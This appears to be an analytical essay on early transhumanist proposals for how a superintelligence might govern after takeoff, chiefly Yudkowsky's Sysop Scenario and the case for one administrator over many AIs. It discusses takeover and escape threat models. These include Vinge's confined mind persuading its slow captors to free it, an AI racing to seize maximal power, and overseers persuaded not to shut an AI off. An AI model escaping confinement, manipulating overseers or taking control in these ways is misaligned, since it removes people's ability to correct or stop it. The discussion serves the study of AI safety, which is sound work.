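# How a superintelligent agent might shape human beliefs and institutions after takeoff

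## Where the idea came from and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human, or any group of humans, at nearly every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, but since the 1960s statisticians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have asked what such a mind would do to the society that made it. Around 2001, two answers took definite form. The first was that the machine could run the physical world as an operating system runs a computer, making certain acts, such as killing, impossible. The second was that it could change what people believe and want through words alone, more effectively than any human speaker. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist then in his early twenties, is the writer most closely associated with both.

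Both answers concern what happens after "takeoff", the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence. They depend on an older argument about why that transition might happen and might be quick.

### The intelligence explosion and the Singularity

The argument begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". It follows only if later improvements keep coming at least as easily as the first. Good's definition does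 not guarantee that, since the design problems might get harder faster than the designers get better.

Good wanted the machine built early, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on it. He also thought it more likely than not that one would be built in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, took a darker view. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good's passage at length, including its proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but he did not expect such a machine to be docile. He wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He called its arrival the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world stop working because minds greater than human drive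 events. He listed several routes to it besides AI, such as computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge also distinguished two meanings of "smarter than human." A "weakly superhuman" mind thinks as a person does, only much faster, while a "strongly superhuman" mind differs in kind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed, would reach one human insight after a thousand years' worth of dog thoughts. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictures the weak kind, but that the world after the Singularity would depend on the strong kind.

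### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

Much of the early debate took place by email. The Extropy Institute, which promoted life extension and other technologies for exceeding human limits, said its Extropians email list began in 1991. According to the Wikipedia entry reproduced in *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026), the list's members included Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology (building objects to atomic specifications).

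In September 1998 the list discussed the Singularity for two weeks, and Vinge took part. The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) already use the terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff". Vinge sorted the possible futures into those two and a third in which no Singularity happens. When asked to bet, he called it foolish but ranked a very hard takeoff as most likely. He ranked second a future with no Singularity because people never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

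Hanson objected that economic growth had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of the human brain, and that computers had become vastly faster over the last century without much change in growth. Even if total computing power were what mattered, and it kept growing at its usual rate once it dominated the economy, he calculated that the economy would double perhaps every two years. That is fast by historical standards but far slower than a transformation in a week. He also complained that many people expected big, fast change but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Judging by that exchange, the complaint was fair, since Vinge gave no derivation for his ranking.

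The same debate also addressed the more basic worry that, if the Singularity is the point where human models fail, nobody can now say anything useful about society after it. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied using the common comparison between humans facing superhuman minds and insects facing humans. He conceded that a butterfly understands nothing about people, but it treats them as large animals to avoid, and in this it is often right. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about far greater minds without following their thoughts. Everything written about government by a superintelligence needs some such modest assumption, which supports predictions about broad constraints and incentives much better than predictions about detailed plans.

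Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a restricted mailing list for people who meant to bring the Singularity about, seeking a more focused group than the Extropians. The announcement praised the Extropians as extremely intelligent but repeated the usual complaints that they discussed too little about what to do now, that nobody had the resources to do it, and that too many posts were poor. The new list's rules excluded philosophy, ethics and the question of whether a given future was desirable, but those subjects soon came back. The first message on a further list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stands for "Shock Level Four". Yudkowsky (2000) explained in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a person's shock level measures which future technologies that person can take in stride, rather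 than has merely heard of. One early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list's biggest subject was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do intellectual work of every kind.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000. On 15 June 2001 it published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length document that defined most of this vocabulary. A draft had circulated among transhumanists since April. Yudkowsky set out to describe how one might build an AI that is benevolent and stays so. The work is design theory, and its claims about superintelligence rest on argument because there was no such system to test.

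Its glossary defines a hard takeoff as one lasting days or hours, while a table near the beginning gives "weeks or hours" and contrasts this with a slow takeoff of months or years. This report calls a takeoff hard if it lasts days or weeks and soft if it lasts years. The difference matters a good deal for institutions, because legislatures and courts can do something in five years, and rivals can catch up, but in a week they can do almost nothing.

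### Seed AI, Friendly AI and volition

A seed AI is a program that understands its own design well enough to improve it, and then uses the improved version to improve itself again. This process is Good's intelligence explosion within a single machine. Yudkowsky's closest example was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. It consisted mostly of rules of thumb that could alter other rules of thumb, including the ones that did the altering. It made these changes by cutting and splicing pieces of code, and discarded the many results that crashed. Eurisko shows that software can rewrite its own rules, but because it had no general intelligence, it provides very little evidence about whether self-improvement can keep accelerating.

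"Friendly AI", with a capital F, is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose goals reliably benefit people and which keeps those goals as it improves itself. The term describes the AI's conduct and does not imply that it has feelings of friendship or any other human instinct. Yudkowsky did not think a list of commands would produce such an AI, and he explained why with an imaginary planet where one political party wants everyone to drive on the right and another wants the left. Both parties want fewer deaths on the road. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side leads to fewer accidents and send the cars there, whatever its programmers believed. Facts can settle this dispute because the parties share an aim and disagree about a fact, but they would not settle a dispute between people whose aims differ.

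Keeping the goals is harder. An AI that can rewrite itself can also rewrite its goals, and Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to try to prevent this by force. He compared a Friendly AI to Gandhi, who could have chosen evil but had no wish to, because he didn't want people to get hurt. The AI would likewise use its existing goals to judge any proposed change to them, and reject the bad ones. But an AI with slightly wrong goals would defend those for the same reason, so Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to treat its goals as hypotheses about what is right and its programmers' corrections as evidence.

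His working answer to what the goals should be was volition, meaning what a person wants and consents to. Under the negative half of "Volition-based Friendliness", the AI must not cause pain, death or alteration that someone does not want, and should do something about such harms where it finds them. Under the positive half, it should try to fulfil people's requests. The standard leaves many old disputes to the individual. Death, for example, would be bad because, and to the extent that, somebody does not want to die.

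Yudkowsky quoted a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* about a polis, a self-contained community of minds running on computers, in which nobody can interfere with a citizen without that citizen's consent. A citizen who goes mad there may suffer for tens of thousands of years, too damaged to ask for help. Alongside the quotation, Yudkowsky asked how the polis defines consent and why the citizen had not authorised help in advance. Before a machine could act on "what a person wants", someone would have to specify much more, including when the person wants it and in what state of mind.

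### Controlling what people do and changing what they think

One way to keep people out of a room is to lock the door. A lock needs no one's agreement and works on everybody, even those who think they have every right to go in, but it covers only that door and stops working when somebody breaks it. Another way is to give people a reason to stay out, such as that the floor is rotten. This works only on people who hear the argument and believe it, but if it succeeds, the door can stand open, and people may also avoid other rooms with old floors and tell their friends to do the same.

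Yudkowsky's Sysop, a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all matter in the solar system, is a very large-scale lock. Superhuman persuasion belongs with the argument about the floor.

An agent could influence an institution by interfering with its operations or by changing people's beliefs. A bank, for example, depends on its records and payment systems, and on its depositors' belief that they can get their money back. An agent that controlled the records could freeze every account, regardless of what depositors believed. It could also close the bank without touching the records by convincing enough depositors that the bank was about to fail, because they would all try to withdraw at once. Similarly, it could physically stop a court's officers from carrying out a judgment, or it could persuade the judges to decide differently or the public to ignore them.

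One kind of power can also lead to the other. Vinge doubted that anyone could keep a superhuman mind safely confined. He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house and able to communicate only with captors who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the captors' time. Eventually, he argued, the prisoner would think of "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free once the captors followed it. Vinge assumes that more time to think reliably makes the prisoner better at influencing people, and a sceptic would want evidence for that. But his example shows why confining a machine may not be enough if people still listen to it.

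Volition is a fairly clear test for locks, since a person can usually say whether she consented to one. It is less clear for arguments, because a successful argument changes what she wants, and afterwards she will consent. Yudkowsky saw an extreme form of this difficulty, in which an AI whose highest aim was to satisfy people as much as possible could do so by altering their brains. He wanted the requirement of consent to rule that out. His short definition of Friendliness does not settle whether a very persuasive conversation could also be an alteration without consent.

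### What to ask of each proposal

The proposals differ a great deal, but for each one we can ask what the system must be able to do, what goals it must have, and who can correct it.

In the 2001 document, Yudkowsky assumes a very capable AI, partly as a deliberate precaution. An engineer designing a toll bridge is cautious if she assumes many heavy trucks, even though a cautious forecast of the bridge's income would assume few drivers. Yudkowsky reasoned like the engineer, and planned for an AI that reaches superintelligence in hours or weeks and has its own advanced nanotechnology. But he also wrote that he considered an extremely fast takeoff the most likely outcome. That is a forecast, and it needs evidence beyond the reasons for planning cautiously. Persuasion requires less of the AI in one respect, because it needs no new physical technology, only skill with people and some way of reaching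 them.

An AI's goals matter more as its power grows. Yudkowsky held that an AI could have nearly absolute physical power without ruling like a human dictator, because the tendency to abuse power is a product of human evolution and a designed mind need not have it. If he was right, how an AI uses its power depends on whether its designers succeeded in giving it the goals they intended.

Most of the corrective measures Yudkowsky proposed apply before takeoff. For instance, a young AI could save its state and stop if its self-improvement suddenly sped up, so that the programmers could catch up. He assumed that nobody could count on being able to switch the AI off after takeoff, so the first version had to reach superintelligence without making an irreparable error. A system that works by persuasion raises a further difficulty, because its users, its overseers and the voters behind them might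 all keep their formal power to switch it off but come to believe that they should not.

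## The Sysop Scenario: a superintelligence as the operating system of the physical world

A "sysop", short for "system operator", ran a computer bulletin board and could delete any file or shut out any user. Yudkowsky was already discussing a superintelligence under that name in March 2000. He replied that the Sysop was not a monkey when a correspondent doubted that such a "theocracy" would be stable from a monkey's point of view.

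Yudkowsky gave a fuller account in a few pages of *Creating Friendly AI* and in its glossary, where he called this operating system for the solar system's matter "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". An ordinary treaty depends on the states that signed it, any of which can break it, whereas the Sysop would be both the treaty and its enforcer. It would do whatever the inhabitants asked, even make them superintelligent too, unless the request broke the rules that protect everyone else.

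### The Transition Guide

A Sysop would have to be preceded by a Transition Guide, the first Friendly AI to become superintelligent. The Guide's task would be to find out what kind of world is possible once minds greater than human exist, and to get people there. It might build a Sysop, or become one, as part of that task.

Yudkowsky expected the Guide to gain physical power quickly. His example was protein folding, the process by which a chain of amino acids curls into the shape that gives a protein its function. In 2001, some laboratories already made DNA to order, and others used DNA to make proteins. He argued that an AI able to solve the folding problem would have nanotechnology as soon as the laboratories could deliver the proteins. That timeline now looks too short. Programs have since become good at predicting how proteins fold, but nanotechnology of the kind he meant has not followed,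 presumably because designing a working molecular machine takes more than predicting folds. He also argued that greater-than-human intelligence is enormous power with or without nanotechnology, which may be true, but the Sysop Scenario depends on having it.

He left the Guide to decide whether to acquire this power at all. He thought it should race to the greatest power it could get, but he made this conditional on the claim that power corrupts only humans. He wanted an AI that could examine the claim and, if necessary, reach the opposite conclusion.

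### The operating-system comparison

An ordinary computer runs many programs in the same memory. If any program could write anywhere in it, a fault in a game could corrupt the payroll data. The kernel, the core of the operating system, therefore gives each running program its own stretch of memory. The program can do anything inside that stretch, including wreck its own data. If it tries to write outside, the hardware blocks the attempt and passes control to the kernel, which usually stops the program and reports an error. A program has to send the kernel a request to use anything shared, such as the disk.

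Harvard course notes describe the aim as ensuring that no running program can violate the system's sharing policies, whether by accident or malice. They add that a kernel, which does not inspect every instruction, can do this only with help from the hardware.

In the Sysop Scenario, matter is like a computer's memory and people are like the programs that use it. Each person owns some matter and can do as she likes with it, but cannot use it to act on anyone else without their consent.

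A Sysop differs from an operating system kernel in what it has to check. A kernel compares a memory address with a table, regardless of what the program is for. A Sysop has to check for consent, which it can't determine from physical movement alone, since a punch that breaks the rules in the street may be the same movement as one allowed in a boxing match.

Lecturers at the University of Minnesota list three properties of a good "reference monitor", the component that decides who may use what: it checks every access, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify thoroughly. A Sysop would be powerful enough to have the first two. It could hardly have the third, because nobody could read through a superintelligence the way an engineer reads through a small kernel. People would have to base their trust in the Sysop on their trust in how the AI it grew from was built.

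### What came from *Diaspora*

Much of the picture comes from Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most humans in the novel are "uploads", minds that run on computers and make up the polises. A few robots roam the solar system, and some biological humans, the "fleshers", remain on Earth. Yudkowsky guessed that a polis might be a few metres across and hold trillions of uploads.

Yudkowsky kept the novel's uploads and the people who stay behind. He also kept the polis's rule of consent, but extended it from one community to all matter. He didn't accept that Egan's many independent polises would stay at peace without a superintelligence, and complained that Egan skips the question of why nobody attacks anybody. He also asked what anyone could do about a polis whose rulers tortured its inhabitants behind unbreakable defenses. His case for a single operating system underneath all the communities rests mostly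 on those two dangers.

### Four steps

Given a hard takeoff, Yudkowsky supposed that the change would go like this:

- (a) The Transition Guide creates nanotechnology by whichever route takes the least physical time.
- (b) It builds a Sysop, or improves itself into one.
- (c) The Sysop sweeps Earth with tiny machines, at whatever scale turns out to be the limit of technology.
- (d) It offers every living person a choice between uploading, with a six-billionth share of the solar system, and staying on Earth. People may also stay for a while to think about it.

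He was answering the worry that only the rich would benefit from the Singularity. He wrote that a Friendly superintelligence with nanotechnology would not care how much money anyone had. The fraction is one divided by the world's population at the time. Including the Sun, one share is about 3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid.

Yudkowsky used the same reasoning to leave Earth to the people who stay. He thought this was fair if they made up at least as large a share of humanity as Earth does of the solar system's mass. With the Sun included, Earth's share is about three millionths, so at least 18,000 of six billion people would have to stay. If only the planets count, the minimum rises to about 13 million. Either number is plausible for a group that wants to go on living as people do now, but the minimum depends heavily on what the Sysop decides to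 divide.

The order of the steps matters more than the sums, because people choose at step (d), when the machines of step (c) are already everywhere. They can refuse uploading and stay on Earth, but they don't get to choose whether Earth has a Sysop.

### The rules for citizens

Yudkowsky called the limits on what people could ask for "citizenship rules" and derived them from Friendliness. He gave examples instead of a set of rules. A Sysop would refuse a request to kill someone, to use more than one's share of the solar system, or to upload or upgrade someone against their will.

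In March 2001 Robert Bradbury, a member of the mailing-list circle, asked how anyone could know or enforce what other people do with their "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Yudkowsky replied that each person would own her computronium but control it through the Sysop's API (application programming interface), the set of requests the Sysop accepts from other software. A request that violated somebody's rights would return an error. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, objected at once that people don't really own matter if someone else can veto what they do with it.

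Communities might still have their own laws. Yudkowsky allowed for "Sysop skins", virtual operating systems that run on top of the real one, so the result could look like Egan's many polises. But if someone made a skin that let them create and abuse another sentient being, the underlying system would intervene. Yudkowsky doubted that the future would look like this, because it did not seem strange enough.

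The same limit would apply on Earth. He borrowed the word "pedestrian" for a person who chooses to stay within human limits and twentieth-century technology despite having other options. Pedestrians would be slower and less sheltered than other people, but they would have rights that faster people couldn't override. The Sysop would keep a presence among them, which he hoped would be unobtrusive, to make sure that nobody on Earth started a torture polis, absorbed the neighbours, or built an AI capable of suffering on a home computer.

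Another rule dealt with copying. An uploaded mind could duplicate itself very fast, and if the Sysop redivided the solar system every time a new citizen appeared, everyone could be destitute within seconds. Yudkowsky proposed dividing the mass once, among the people alive at the Singularity, and tracking property after that. Anyone who wanted to create a new citizen would first have to give them at least one "Minimum Living Space", which might be enough computing power to think at full speed and form new memories until the end of the universe, or at least until mining probes came back from Alpha Centauri.

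If one share contains a thousand Minimum Living Spaces, its owner and all her copies and descendants could never number more than a thousand unless they acquired resources from elsewhere. However fast they multiplied, they would use up only their own inheritance. The rule prevents copying from causing poverty, but it still allows inequality, since a citizen created with the bare minimum would live beside others who each own a third of Ceres. Yudkowsky offered the rule only to show that the problem has a solution, and added that resources might be so plentiful that nobody would need it.

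### A laser, a simulation and a starship

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky suggested that the Sysop's interface could be transparent for a person who strongly dislikes the appearance of interference. He could do anything he wanted with his own matter, but if he tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, he would get an "illegal operation" error.

This case requires little moral judgement, but the Sysop needs to know in advance where the laser points, how strong it is, whose house is in the way, and whether the owner has asked for a demolition. Light crosses a hundred metres in a third of a microsecond, so an inquiry begun after the shot would be too late. The system therefore has to monitor what people are building everywhere and at all times, including the great majority who are building something harmless. The transparent interface hides this monitoring from the man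 with the laser but does not reduce it. Yudkowsky admitted that the example sounded like a child's fantasy, and said he meant only that an omnipotent system need not be meddlesome.

Other cases came up in a March 2001 email discussion with the same title as Hanson's essay *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), first published the day before. Hanson advised people who might be inside a simulation, whereas Yudkowsky's correspondents wanted to know what a Sysop would let them simulate.

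Justin Corwin described a game theory experiment in which he would model some intelligences of about human level in an abstract environment. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would kill them by reclaiming the matter they ran on. Yudkowsky asked whether Corwin would like to discover that he was a figure in someone's imagination and so had no rights. Under the Sysop, Corwin could not run the experiment in enough detail to produce citizens, and would have to study the question more abstractly. A few days later Yudkowsky stated a general principle that a creator has some control over what he creates, but the creation then becomes an independent citizen, and having made it gives him no right to command it.

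This goes much further than the laser. Nothing leaves Corwin's property, so to enforce the rule the Sysop has to examine the computations that people run in private. For an uploaded person, those would include her own thoughts. The Sysop also has to decide which computations are minds. Corwin's inhabitants were to be human-equivalent "or maybe a little less", and somewhere below that there must be a point at which a simulation has no one in it. Philosophers disagree about where that point is, and the operating-system comparison does not help to find it.

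Bradbury also raised a nastier case, in which he manufactured a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and who had a built-in memory of having agreed to it. Yudkowsky said that this was probably child abuse, but he was not sure. If a real woman had come to accept such a fate through natural growth, without coercion or false beliefs, a modified copy of her might be permissible, however horrifying it seemed to people now. So the Sysop would have to consider how a person came to be someone who consents, as well as whether she consents.

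The Sysop would sometimes have to consider consent that nobody has given yet. For example, a person might want to live as Buffy, the television vampire slayer, in a completely convincing world. Yudkowsky thought the person would normally have to keep enough real memory to go on consenting, because Buffy would never agree to be stuck in that world. The person could forget everything only if the simulated personality would consent and would be willing to take the real memories back afterwards.

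When another correspondent, Emlyn, protested that nobody could know what a Sysop would forbid, Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong question, and that what mattered was how far you expect the Sysop to decide such cases correctly. This is a large concession, because the scenario began with a rule that a machine could apply, but in hard cases people have to trust the Sysop's judgment.

Corwin also asked why he couldn't leave. Yudkowsky replied that all the matter in the solar system would be "SysopMatter", including Corwin's starship and probably Corwin. Any tools he took to Alpha Centauri would make more of it there. Corwin wouldn't notice any of this until he tried to torture somebody.

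The Sysop's jurisdiction would thus travel with matter and spread wherever people settled. A ship near Alpha Centauri would wait almost nine years for an answer from Earth, so the matter on board would have to make decisions itself, and many separate decision-makers would have to keep agreeing with one another for as long as people travel. Yudkowsky supposed that unmodified biology could probably stay free of the Sysop, so if a pedestrian attacked another with his bare hands, something outside his body would have to notice and stop him.

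### What the watching would cost

In August 2001 the transhumanist Anders Sandberg objected that a ruling AI would have to handle about as much information as the whole society it ruled. As society grew more complex, the AI would have to grow too, and eventually either growth would stop or monitoring would take up most of society's resources. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute replied that the Sysop would only need to match the intelligence of the most complex entity under it. It would study each new thing once, keep the "recipe", and place copies of itself wherever they were needed. He expected its use of resources to be steady, like that of electricity or government now.

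Atkins's answer works for things that come in standard types, such as lasers, because a Sysop that understands one laser understands most of them. It works much less well for minds, which differ from one another, keep changing, and can combine. Jim Fehlinger, another correspondent, had pointed out in March that a Sysop would have to out-think any group of its clients that might conspire against it.

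Sandberg also suspected that there are threats no finite computation can identify. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything it met to see what it does, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. But a simulation shows only what happens during the period it covers, so it could miss a device that becomes harmful after a thousand years. The method could also break the rule in Corwin's case. To check whether his experiment would contain suffering people, the Sysop might have to simulate it in enough detail to create them.

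Protecting people from accidents would require even more monitoring. Jeff Bone recalled an actuary's estimate that people who never aged, fell ill or met with deliberate violence would still live only about 600 years on average, because of accidents. He argued that a Sysop would need very detailed simulations of the physical world to warn people in time, and that physics limits how accurate those simulations can be. Atkins thought a Sysop would be worth creating even if it prevented only a tenth of the harm. That standard is reasonable for earthquakes but too low for a peace treaty.

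### Unix Reality and altered physics

Some people on the lists tried to keep the Sysop's rules without having a Sysop enforce them. Worley proposed what Yudkowsky called the Unix Scenario or Unix Reality, after the operating system whose all-powerful administrator account is called "root". In Worley's version, "root" is not a conscious process. The underlying layer of reality prevents one person from harming another without consent, much as a locked file does not open. Michael Anissimov's "ontotechnology" scenarios go further, with the first Friendly superintelligence adjusting the laws of physics themselves to enforce the rule.

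Yudkowsky thought Worley's version was less plausible than his own but easier for people to accept. He was replying in December 2001 to the writer Damien Broderick, who had tried names such as "Custodian" and "Steward" and found the idea rather offensive under any of them. Yudkowsky objected that such names brought in human politics. He said people imagine a mind in charge as a tribal chief who will boss them around, but are not frightened by physical laws. He argued that a superintelligence with no wish to interfere could be as solid a safeguard as a physical impossibility, and asked what difference it made, except to human psychology, whether the rule came from a Sysop, from Unix Reality or from physics.

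A Sysop that reasons would differ from a fixed physical law in at least two ways. First, known physical laws deal with quantities like mass and charge, not consent. A layer of reality that could tell the boxing match from the street fight, or settle Bradbury's case, would have to do most of the Sysop's reasoning, whether or not it was conscious. Second, a Sysop that misjudged something could change its mind, but a rule fixed in physics would stay wrong unless its makers had left a way to alter it. A fixed rule would, however, avoid the risk of drift that comes with a mind.

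### A prediction about what a Friendly AI would choose

*Creating Friendly AI* calls the Sysop Scenario "subgoal content", meaning that it is desirable only because of what it leads to. A Friendly AI would choose to become a Sysop only if it expected good results. Yudkowsky did not propose to program an AI to become one, and he wrote that the programmers do not get to decide whether a Sysop is a good idea. If someone showed him that independent civilisations were not dangerous, or that a Sysop would not help, he would no longer have a reason to expect one.

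In a March 2001 email, Yudkowsky likewise called the scenario a consequence of Friendliness given his own model of reality, and "not intrinsic to Friendliness". If the scenario failed badly enough, he wrote, the AI would stop being a Sysop but remain Friendly. In a December email he called it "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", useful because it showed that the problem of war between superhuman beings had at least one comprehensible solution. His colleagues stressed the same distinction. Atkins reported in August that the institute had removed nearly all mention of the Sysop from its website months earlier and now spoke of the "Transition Guide". In a later exchange that Bone quoted, Atkins wrote that the institute "is not about building a Sysop".

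The distinction is real, but people who build a machine and expect it to take charge of the solar system bear some responsibility if it does, even if they left the choice to the machine. Yudkowsky also treated a moral question as a matter of prediction. He listed the claim that imposing any single moral rule on everyone is morally unacceptable among the "factual statements" that would oblige a Friendly AI to allow many independent civilisations. Someone who holds that view may agree with him about every consequence of a Sysop and still reject it, so no forecast will settle their disagreement.

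He ended by allowing that all of this might be as wrong as a guess about the present made a thousand years ago, so he wanted the Guide to be able to think for itself. But that would leave people with little evidence for judging whether to trust its decision, because an AI that rightly judged a Sysop to be necessary and an AI with slightly wrong goals could both take steps (a) to (c) and give the same explanation for them.

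## Why one administrator instead of many

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for expecting a Friendly AI to prefer a Sysop to many independent powers in about a page of *Creating Friendly AI*. They amount to an argument with four premises:

1. The first AI to become superintelligent gains a decisive lead, so it can decide whether it will have any rivals.
2. If attack beats defence, a world of many independent AIs will sooner or later include an aggressor, which will conquer the others.
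3. If defence beats attack, nobody can stop a community whose rulers torture the people inside it.
4. Only a single enforcer underneath all the communities prevents both the conquest and the torture.

The first AI can become a Sysop because of its lead, and the two dangers give it a reason to do so. The argument also depends on this AI being Friendly, since an AI with bad goals would have its own reasons to get rid of rivals.

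### The deck of cards and the hell polis

Yudkowsky imagined that each new AI founded its own polis when it became superintelligent, so that people could live under whichever version of Friendliness they preferred. Most of these AIs would be good, but occasionally one would be an "evil solipsist" that ruined only its own polis, and eventually one would be an evil aggressor that swallowed everyone not already behind strong defences. He compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

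A series of AIs need not include an aggressor, however long it is. If every new AI has at least some fixed chance of being one, however small, then an aggressor becomes almost certain as the number of AIs grows. But each new AI's chance might be lower than the last one's. If the chance is 1% for the first AI and halves with each one after that, the chance that any of them is an aggressor is less than 2%, even if the series never ends.

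The risk might fall if good AIs make the world safer for the next ones. Yudkowsky expected that a Friendly AI working on nanotechnology would gladly develop defences and refuse to develop weapons. But he also expected computing power to keep getting cheaper, which would presumably let more people build an AI with less care.

If defences are unbreakable, the remaining danger is a hell polis, whose rulers could create trillions of people to torture. Nobody outside could stop them. Yudkowsky thought this problem was even worse than conquest.

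He thought either attack or defence could win at the limit of technology, even though weapons advanced faster than defences in the twentieth century and no shield survives a direct hit by a nuclear weapon. He meant his argument to cover both cases.

Nuclear weapons also suggest a gap in this argument. Nuclear attack has had the advantage over defence for decades, yet no nuclear power has conquered the rest, largely because each fears retaliation. An AI that cared little about its own survival, or kept copies of itself in distant places, might be harder to deter. Deterrence also has to work every year, and even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over time.

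### One hundred AIs or one

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on whether attack or defence wins. Suppose there are 100 independent AIs of equal power, each with a 1% chance of being malign. The chance that all of them are good is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one is malign. A single administrator with the same individual risk would have only a 1% chance of being malign.

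| | If attack beats defence | If defence beats attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent AIs | 63% chance of losing everything | Expected loss of 1% of the world, in scattered pieces |
| One administrator | 1% chance of losing everything | 1% chance of losing everything |

Suppose the choice is between a single administrator and a hundred AIs that each control a hundredth of the world, and that any AI has a 1% chance of being malign. If attack is stronger than defence, one malign AI is enough to conquer the rest, so a single administrator is far safer. If defence is stronger, a malign AI ruins only its own share. On average, one of the hundred AIs is malign, so the expected loss is 1% of the world, the same as under a single administrator.

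But the risk is spread differently. With 100 AIs behind good defences, there is a 98% chance that no more than three communities become hell poleis, and practically no chance that all of them do. With one administrator, there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing everything. Someone who cares most about the survival of humanity should prefer the 100 AIs, because there will almost certainly be survivors. But the 100 AIs also bring a 63% chance of at least one hell polis, so the administrator is the better choice for anyone who thinks that none must ever exist. The share of the world lost may also understate the suffering, since the rulers of a hell polis could fill their hundredth of the world with victims.

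The comparison assumes that the administrator is as likely to be malign as the average member of the hundred. If attack wins, the administrator is the better choice as long as its chance of being malign is below 63%, but if defence wins, it is the worse choice on average if that chance is above 1%. A person who gives attack a 10% chance of winning would expect to lose about 7% of the world with 100 AIs, and so should reject an administrator with an 8% chance of being malign.

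These sums also assume that the AIs go wrong independently, but AIs built by similar methods from similar data would probably share some flaws. In the extreme case, all 100 are copies of one design, and either all of them are good or all are malign. The chance of meeting a malign AI is then only 1%, so the deck argument no longer applies. But the defences between the communities no longer protect anybody, because if one community's AI is malign, so are all the others. The 100 copies therefore carry the same risk as one administrator.

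A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose a shared flaw has a 0.5% chance of corrupting every AI, and each AI also has a 0.5% chance of going wrong independently. The chance of at least one malign AI is then about 40%, and the chance of losing everything is 0.5% even if defence wins.

### Whether several AIs could check each other

In 2004 Mark Waser, a correspondent on the SL4 list, argued that good engineering calls for redundancy. He described a Friendly AI that adopts what looks like an improvement to its goals. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the improvement turns out to be catastrophic for humanity. Three other Friendly AIs, which never adopted it, outvote the mistaken one.

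Waser's AIs differ from the hundred above because none of them can act alone. If four AIs each have an independent 1% chance of making a certain mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 4%, but the chance that at least three do is about four in a million. So the risk from having many AIs depends heavily on whether each can do harm alone or they must agree before anything happens.

Yudkowsky replied with a passage from a letter he had written to Drexler in 2003. It describes a culture that sends urgent messages by runner. A runner may fail because of a bad knee, a heart attack or a stomach pain, so people learn never to rely on one. Then runners appear who can merge into a single runner with spare parts. A merged pair fails only if both copies of the same part fail, whereas two separate runners both fail if each has any fault.

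If a runner has ten vital parts and each has a 5% chance of failing, one runner gets through about 60% of the time, at least one of two separate runners 84% of the time, and a merged pair more than 97%. Yudkowsky added that a merged runner would probably be much more reliable than a dozen separate ones. That is false with ten parts, because at least one of the dozen almost always gets through, but true with a hundred, when the merged pair gets through about 78% of the time and at least one of the dozen only about 7%.

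In *Creating Friendly AI*, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if you can't do something using one AI, you can't do it using two. He argued that people work in groups because they can't join their brains and because all human brains are about the same size. Nobody would replace one human worker with ten chimpanzees. He accepted that groups of people are often more trustworthy than individuals, but he thought this was because people rationalise their own mistakes in ways that fool themselves more easily than others. He thought this habit had evolved in humans and that an AI need not have it.

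Yudkowsky was right that one system can contain its own spare parts and hold internal votes. But a spare part helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original, and a mistake in the design of an AI's goals would be present in every copy. Several teams working separately are more likely to make different mistakes. Merging their AIs afterwards would keep this advantage only if the merged system preserved the differences. Waser made a related point when he said that a single AI with strong enough internal partitions should count as several AIs.

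Yudkowsky's letter also gives a different reason to doubt that having many AIs would make people safer. He imagined two equally powerful AIs, one that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staples. They might well divide the solar system instead of fighting over it. But neither would gain by leaving a share for humans, so both would do better by dividing that share too. To humans, this would look much like a single AI that wanted both. He thought that humans extend their laws to weaker people partly because of an evolved sense of fairness, which the AIs would lack unless somebody gave it to them.

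A balance of power among AIs would protect people only if at least some of the AIs cared about them, or if people had something the AIs needed. People already rely on specialists who have more in common with each other than with their clients. Criminal trials mostly work, for example, even though prosecutors and defence lawyers share a jargon and meet each other far more often than either meets a particular defendant. But this comparison gives limited comfort, because lawyers also share the human sense of fairness that Yudkowsky was talking about.

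### Attackers who need help

Many separate states could prevent both conquest and torture without a single superintelligence if defence had a large but limited advantage over attack. Suppose there are 100 equally powerful states, and an attacker needs ten times the defender's resources to win. A lone aggressor would fail, but ten neighbours acting together could invade a state that tortured its inhabitants. They would first have to find out about the torture and agree to stop it.

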